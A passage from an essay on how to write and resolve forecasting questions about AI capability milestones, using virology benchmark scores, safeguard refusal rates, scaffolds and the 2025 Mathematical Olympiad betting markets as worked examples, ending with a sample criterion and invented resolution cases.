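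The public-release date also assumes that the released GPT-5.5 was about as good as the version SecureBio tested. A drop of just over two points would undo the pass. There is some reason to doubt this assumption, because GPT-5.5's score on World Class Bio differs between SecureBio's reports. SecureBio gave it 53.2% in April, but its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol implies about 59%, since it puts Sol at 68% and about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5. The increase may come from a different scaffold or scoring rule. A similar decrease on VCT would have made GPT-5.6 Sol the first OpenAI model to pass, in July.

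The Grok 4 row counts only under a loose criterion. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports VCT scores of 60% for the version sold to businesses and 71% for the version in its consumer apps, both with safeguards removed. The card doesn't state the answer format. Both scores are well above SecureBio's record on the full test nine months later, so the text-only questions or something else in the set-up probably made the test easier. The 11-point gap between the versions equals a year of progress at VCT's usual pace, although with about 100 questions, chance could explain several of those points. The gap didn't affect the date here because both versions passed.

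The date of record also matters for Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that xAI had released the model without publishing any safety tests, and the card is dated 20 August. If a question closed on 31 July and used the release date, the answer would have appeared to be No until the card came out almost three weeks later, and then changed to Yes.

### Why 50% means less in single-select form

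A score of 50% takes less skill in the single-select format, where a model can guess or rule out options, so the 16 months between o1 and GPT-5.5 don't measure how long AI took to reach the same level of skill under stricter marking. OpenAI gives an average score for human experts of 40% on its single-select version, compared with 22.1% on the multiple-response one. A model at 50% is therefore 10 percentage points ahead of the experts on the single-select version and about 28 points ahead on the multiple-response one.

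GPT-4o and o1 have scores in both formats, which allows a rough conversion. OpenAI reports that deep research, its agent for writing long reports from web sources, scored 62% in single-select form without safeguards, 21 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore scored about 41% in that form, and TakeOverBench lists it at 19% in the multiple-response format. For o1, the two scores are 59% and 35%. A single-select score of 50% is halfway between the two models, so it corresponds to about 27% in the multiple-response format. The conversion is approximate because the two versions used slightly different questions, but a 50% milestone set with OpenAI's scores in mind is little more than half as high as a 50% milestone in SecureBio's format.

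The rule of thumb also fails if the score difference and the pace come from different formats. In single-select form, deep research scored 55% with its safeguards on, seven points less than without them. Because o1 and o3 tied in this format, the pace over the four months between them was zero, and the seven points can't sensibly be converted into months. Dividing by 0.9, the pace from a different format, would give a misleading answer of eight months.

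### Which choices moved the date most

Switching from a developer's single-select score to an independent multiple-response score moved the date by at least 16 months, far more than any other choice for which there is evidence. The switch changes both the format and the source of the score, but the format almost certainly accounts for most of the difference. In the multiple-response format, o1 scored 35%, far below the threshold. When the format is the same, Anthropic's own score for Mythos Preview and SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 give dates in the same week.

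Counting text-only developer scores moved the date by about nine months, while counting pre-release tests moved it by at most four weeks. Counting pre-release tests would matter more for a model whose developer waited longer to release it.

Counting refusals as wrong made no difference with filters off, since GPT-5.5 refused nothing. The production version is a bigger unknown. If its filters blocked more than about 4% of the questions, or 12 of the 322, and those questions were of average difficulty, its score would fall below 50%. The later OpenAI models have more room:

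- At a 5% refusal rate, GPT-5.6 Sol would be the first OpenAI model to pass, in July 2026.
- At 10%, it would be GPT-6 Astra, in September.
- At 20%, even GPT-6.2 Astra would score only about 49%, and none of these models would have passed yet.

A modest filter could therefore have moved the date by five months or more, so how to treat refusals is the choice most worth checking for a question about what ordinary users can get.

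### Agent tasks

Safeguards can matter even more when a model has to carry out a task. On SecureBio's test of whether agents can defeat the checks on DNA orders, the first filters-off variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. If refusals count as wrong, a milestone based on the updated variant could stay unmet for as long as OpenAI keeps those safeguards. The rule of thumb doesn't work here because it requires a rising score, and even with all biological safeguards removed, the score fell from 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra to 69.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

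Scaffolds and tools can also improve results more than a new model does. On a programming task outside biology, Anthropic asked its models to make a piece of code run as fast as possible, and treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to about 40 hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one, while the newer Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold. Opus 4.6 would therefore have met a 300-fold milestone if any scaffold counted, but if only the standard one counted, the milestone would not have been met until Mythos Preview.

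In the virus-database test that Nasri and colleagues ran, the special search program let Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, pass a 90% milestone. Without the program, only GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, passed it. Measured by release date, the program therefore moved the milestone 11 months earlier. But the test was published in 2026, so a question that used release dates would date the milestone to before anyone had shown that a model could meet it. For agent tasks with an open scaffold rule, the date of the test run or the publication date is a better choice.

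## Writing the full criterion and ruling on disputes

A question writer should decide what a Yes is meant to prove before choosing any test condition. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any AI safety test measured and which claims that supports. In her example, someone who can pick the capital of Laos from four cities but can't name it without the list has shown a different kind of knowledge from someone who can. She also notes that finding errors planted in a published protocol isn't direct evidence that a model can help with a failed experiment. A writer interested in failed experiments should therefore prefer VCT to ProtocolQA.

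### Three purposes, three sets of choices

| Choice | The ability exists somewhere | Ordinary users can get it | A determined user with moderate means can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Any, released or not | Products that any adult can use at a low price | Anything on public sale or free to download, including modified versions |
| Safeguards | Off, if the developer allows it | On, and refusals count as wrong | On for products, as downloaded for other models |
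| Tools and scaffold | Any | The product's defaults | Any public ones, within a budget |
| Attempts | Any number, if an automatic method picks one final answer without the key | One | As many as the budget allows, under the same rule |
| Source of the score | Independent or developer | Independent first | Independent first |
| Date of record | Publication of the score | Public availability | The day the last necessary part became public |

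The budget in the last column could be $5 a question. The date rule in that column matters when a scaffold is newer than the model it runs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 90% on virus-database searches only when it used the gget virus program, so the milestone would date from the first day both were public, not the model's release.

If the test and threshold are the same, anything an ordinary user can get must exist, and a determined user can get it too. A forecaster who gives the second column a higher probability than the first has probably made a mistake, unless the two questions accept different sources.

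### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad markets

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), both scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Olympiad graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. Neither company had released its model. Several betting markets covered the event, and whether traders won or lost could depend on which market they had chosen.

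The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, grew out of a 2022 bet between AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its price was 45% shortly before the results and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, according to a comment on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

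A narrower Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), instead resolved No on 29 July. The resolver cited a MathArena evaluation in which no public model came close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper reported better results with a public model, but the resolver rejected the paper because its researchers had given the model hints and sampled 20 solutions.

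On Polymarket, where people bet real money, about $1 million changed hands on whether "any AI" would win gold at the 2025 math olympiad. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records that the market's rules named only two sources for deciding the outcome, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad. XTX Markets, the trading firm that created the second, describes the goal as a publicly shared model. The Grand Challenge's organizers wanted developers to open-source their models before the contest. Neither body was likely to certify a secret model, and in the last recorded trades, a share that would pay $1 if the market resolved Yes cost 0.1 cents. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the same two bodies for verification.

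Some traders anticipated this in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. One pointed out that real-money markets stood at about 30% and Manifold at about 70%, and another guessed that the real-money markets were about open-source models. If so, much of the 40-point gap came from the wording rather than disagreement about AI. Polymarket kept the same two sources for its 2026 market, and Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes trading there at 82 cents. Traders buying Yes at that price must have expected either an open model to win or a looser ruling.

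The Manifold market was also ambiguous about when the AI had to exist. Christiano had given an 8% chance that an AI "built before the IMO" would win gold, while Yudkowsky had given at least 16% to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. A model finished in October could have met Yudkowsky's condition but not Christiano's. After people had been betting for years, Christiano told traders that he would judge by the 2025 contest and a system built before it, and one of them thanked him for settling the point. Manifold voided a sweepstakes version of the same market because its criteria were "not really good enough", according to a reply to a trader on the site.

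Christiano also published rules for details that a company might leave out:

- If a company didn't state the running time, he would ask. If it didn't answer, and the system seemed to benefit from huge amounts of computing, he would assume that it had exceeded the contest's limit of four and a half hours a day.
- If the company made its attempt within a week of the contest, he would assume that it hadn't adjusted the system after seeing the problems, unless there were clear signs that it had. A longer delay would weaken that assumption.
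- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.
- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won.

These rules are a good model for biology because they set in advance which side loses when a report leaves out a detail. They give the company the benefit of the doubt on grading, since outsiders can read the proofs, but not on running time, which outsiders can't check.

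Forecasters may learn little even from a clear ruling. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five IMO problems AI systems solved were no harder than ones they could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed.

### A sample criterion for ordinary users

This criterion is for the middle column of the table. The numbers, dates and companies are placeholders.

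> **Will a public AI product score 65% or more on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by 31 December 2027?** The test consists of all 322 questions in SecureBio's original edition, with their images, in the multiple-response format. A question earns credit only if the product selects every true statement and no false one. By 31 December 2027, any adult in the United States must be able to use the product, free or for at most $50 a month, without applying for approval. The evaluator must test it with the safeguards ordinary users get, use the default tools and reasoning effort, and allow one attempt at each question per run. If SecureBio forbids web search, a score without it counts. Refusals, blocked requests and empty answers count as wrong. Answers from a built-in fallback model count. If a report drops refusals but gives the refusal rate, the resolver multiplies the score by the share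 of questions answered. A published score qualifies if it meets all these conditions. If a report doesn't mention one of them, the resolver asks its publisher, waits 14 days and, without an answer, assumes that the evaluator didn't meet it. For each product, the resolver uses the highest-ranked source that publishes a qualifying score by 1 March 2028, in this order: SecureBio, another evaluator that the developer doesn't own, the developer. The score is the average of all complete runs. If there were fewer than ten runs, the product needs 67% to pass. If the report doesn't give the number of runs, the resolver assumes one. If SecureBio stops testing new models on the original edition, VCT-v2 counts instead, provided that SecureBio has published scores on both editions for at least two models and each model's two scores are within two points. No other test may replace VCT. The question resolves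 Yes if any product passes. It resolves No if none passes and products from at least two of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have failing scores published on or after 1 October 2027. Otherwise the resolver annuls it. Corrections count only if they are published by 15 March 2028.

Clause 3 includes a conversion because SecureBio often excludes refusals. A product that gets 68% of its answers right and refuses 4% of the questions has a converted score of 65.3%, which passes if there were ten runs. If it refuses 6%, its converted score is 63.9% and it fails.

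The two-point margin in clause 5 protects against a lucky run. If runs vary as much as GPT-5.5's seem to, a product whose true average is just under 65% would reach 67% in a single run only about 2% of the time. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has a similar clause for a $300,000 bet on whether US output per person will rise by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. If the official figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the government's third estimate. Revisions published after they settle don't change the result.

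Clause 7 will sometimes exclude a real pass because the report lacks required details. That seems better than accepting reports that don't state the answer format, which alone could change a score by 15 points or more. The clause doesn't require details such as the wording of the prompt, which matter less and which reports often omit.

### When nobody runs the exact test

The main objection to a criterion like this is that no one may ever publish a score that meets it, while a vague question would at least get an answer. As of early December 2026, no published VCT score seems to cover a production version with refusals counted as wrong. A detailed criterion also takes the writer more time. In a reply to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one commenter warns that many people wouldn't write questions if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires.

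If a missing score means No, the forecast depends partly on whether anyone runs the test. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some product could pass and a 50% chance that anyone runs the specified test. The right forecast is 40%, and a reader who takes that as the chance that a product could pass will badly underestimate it. If a missing score annuls the question instead, the right forecast is 80%, as long as evaluators are equally likely to test and publish whether or not a product could pass.

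Metaculus warns about questions whose only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment. Such questions reward forecasters for leaning towards Yes. Clause 9 makes No possible but still favours Yes, because one passing product is enough for Yes while No requires failing scores from two companies. Requiring only one failing score would remove the imbalance, but then a test of one mediocre product could resolve the question as No.

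There are four ways to make an exact question more likely to resolve properly.

Fallback sources take the least effort to add. Metaculus' *Question template* has a line for primary and secondary sources, and Metaculus administrators try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent unless the question forbids it. However, fallback sources provide weaker evidence. Under clause 6, the question could resolve Yes on 1 March based on a developer's score, even if SecureBio's own test would have contradicted that result in April.

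A writer can also ask a strict question and a loose one together. The loose version of the sample would accept any VCT score on SecureBio's dashboard for any public model, and a resolver could settle it in minutes. If it resolves Yes before the strict version has a score, readers know that the ability exists but not whether safeguards keep it from ordinary users. But forecasters then divide their attention between two questions. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, a strict version of the Olympiad question, had only 15 forecasters at one point.

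Someone could commission the test. Active Site's laboratory trial gave forecasters a definite result to predict, but it took eight weeks. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of repeat trials in 2026 and 2030. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with LLMs would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Nobody can grade those forecasts unless someone pays for the trials. VCT is much cheaper to run, so the harder part is getting permission to use the questions and finding staff. The sponsor should have no financial stake in the outcome and should commit, before seeing the score, to publishing it.

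The last option is a named panel. Metaculus assigns Resolution Councils of one or more people to questions that might be among the top 1% on the site by impact. A panel can handle situations the question writer didn't foresee, but forecasters then have to predict its members' judgement as well as the event. Choosing the judge late is riskier. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear what counted as "regularly" selling it or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide. The growth bet also leaves its arbiter to be chosen later, so the parties may have to agree on one during a dispute.

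For most biology milestones, fallback sources and a second, looser version of the question should be enough. A commissioned test makes sense when a funder or government plans to act on the answer. A panel is best kept for disputes that the question's wording can't settle, and its members should be named when the question opens.

### A resolver's procedure

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters agree to be scored by them. The steps below build on its published guidance.

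1. **Fix the text.** Save the criterion as it stood when the question opened, along with any dated clarifications. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after opening, because people have already forecast on the old wording. The background section can't override the criterion.
2. **List the evidence.** Record every score that might count, who published it and when, and which test conditions the report states. Save copies of the pages.
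3. **Test each clause.** Mark each score as meeting the clause, failing it or silent. Do this before working out which outcome the marks lead to, since it is easy to read a clause generously when the answer seems obvious.
4. **Apply the default rules.** Ask the publisher about missing details, then use the defaults as written. If the text has no default, choose the most reasonable reading of the words and not the outcome the author probably hoped for.
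5. **Publish the reasons.** Name the score and the clause that decided the outcome. The resolver of Manifold's public-model market did this well enough for traders to argue with specific points. The resolver also promised to refund Yes bettors twice what they would have won if the same prompting method reached gold or near-gold at the next Olympiad.
6. **Void only as a last resort.** Metaculus has two ways to do this. "Ambiguous" is for unclear facts, such as conflicting reports about what happened. "Annulled" is for cases where the facts are clear but the question isn't, or where one of its assumptions has failed, as when OpenAI dropped the risk category that a question relied on. Forecasters get no score in either case.

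Metaculus can re-resolve a question if it finds that the first ruling was wrong given the information available at the time. It requires stronger evidence for complaints that nobody raised while the question was open, so forecasters who spot a gap should report it early.

The procedure could easily take longer than the 15 minutes Metaculus normally allows, especially if the resolver has to write to a developer. Metaculus makes exceptions for questions it considers important enough. A writer can also save time by putting the most likely source first, so that the resolver needs the later clauses only if that source fails.

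### Three invented cases

**An internal model passes before the question closes and is released afterwards.** A developer's unreleased model scores 69% on 10 December 2027. The developer releases it on 20 January 2028 and publishes the score the same day.

The score appeared before the 1 March publication deadline, but it doesn't count under the sample criterion because clause 2 requires the product itself to be available by 31 December. The resolver can't declare No on this basis alone, because clause 9 requires recent failing scores from two companies.

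This score would also not count for a question about whether the ability exists somewhere, because the table dates such milestones by publication. If the developer had announced the result in December, that question would have resolved Yes. Using the test date would give Yes in either case, but the resolver would have to rely on the developer's account of what happened on 10 December.

The developer reports a score of 68% for its product, which passes, but doesn't state the number of attempts. SecureBio tests the same product ten times under the conditions in clauses 1 to 4 and gets an average of 63%, which is too low to pass.

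Clause 6 settles this without any need to explain the gap. SecureBio comes first on the list, so the product fails.

The ruling is harder if SecureBio never tested the product. The resolver writes to the developer, gets no reply within 14 days and assumes that the model had more than one attempt at each question, so the 68% doesn't qualify. This may be unfair, because if the developer had reported its best run out of ten, luck would typically have added about 1.5 points, and the product would still have been above 65%. But if a question counted as correct whenever either of two attempts was right, the boost could be much larger, because a model with a 50% chance on each attempt has a 75% chance of getting at least one right. The resolver can't tell which happened, so the product counts as untested, and its score can't contribute to a No either.

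**SecureBio replaces the test midway.** In June 2027, SecureBio stops running the original edition on new models. In November, a product averages 66% on VCT-v2 over ten runs that meet the other conditions.

The resolver checks whether the new edition qualifies under clause 8. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each scored almost the same on both editions. Two models are enough, so the 66% counts and the question resolves Yes.

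Suppose that SecureBio retires both editions in June and starts a harder test, on which the same product scores 58%. Without clause 8, which rules out replacement tests, Metaculus administrators would look for an equivalent source and have to guess what 58% on the new test would have been on the old one. Several products may have failed the original edition in the spring, but under clause 9 the resolver ignores those scores because better products could have appeared by December. If no product passed before the test closed, the resolver should annul the question, since it was written on the assumption that VCT would still be running.
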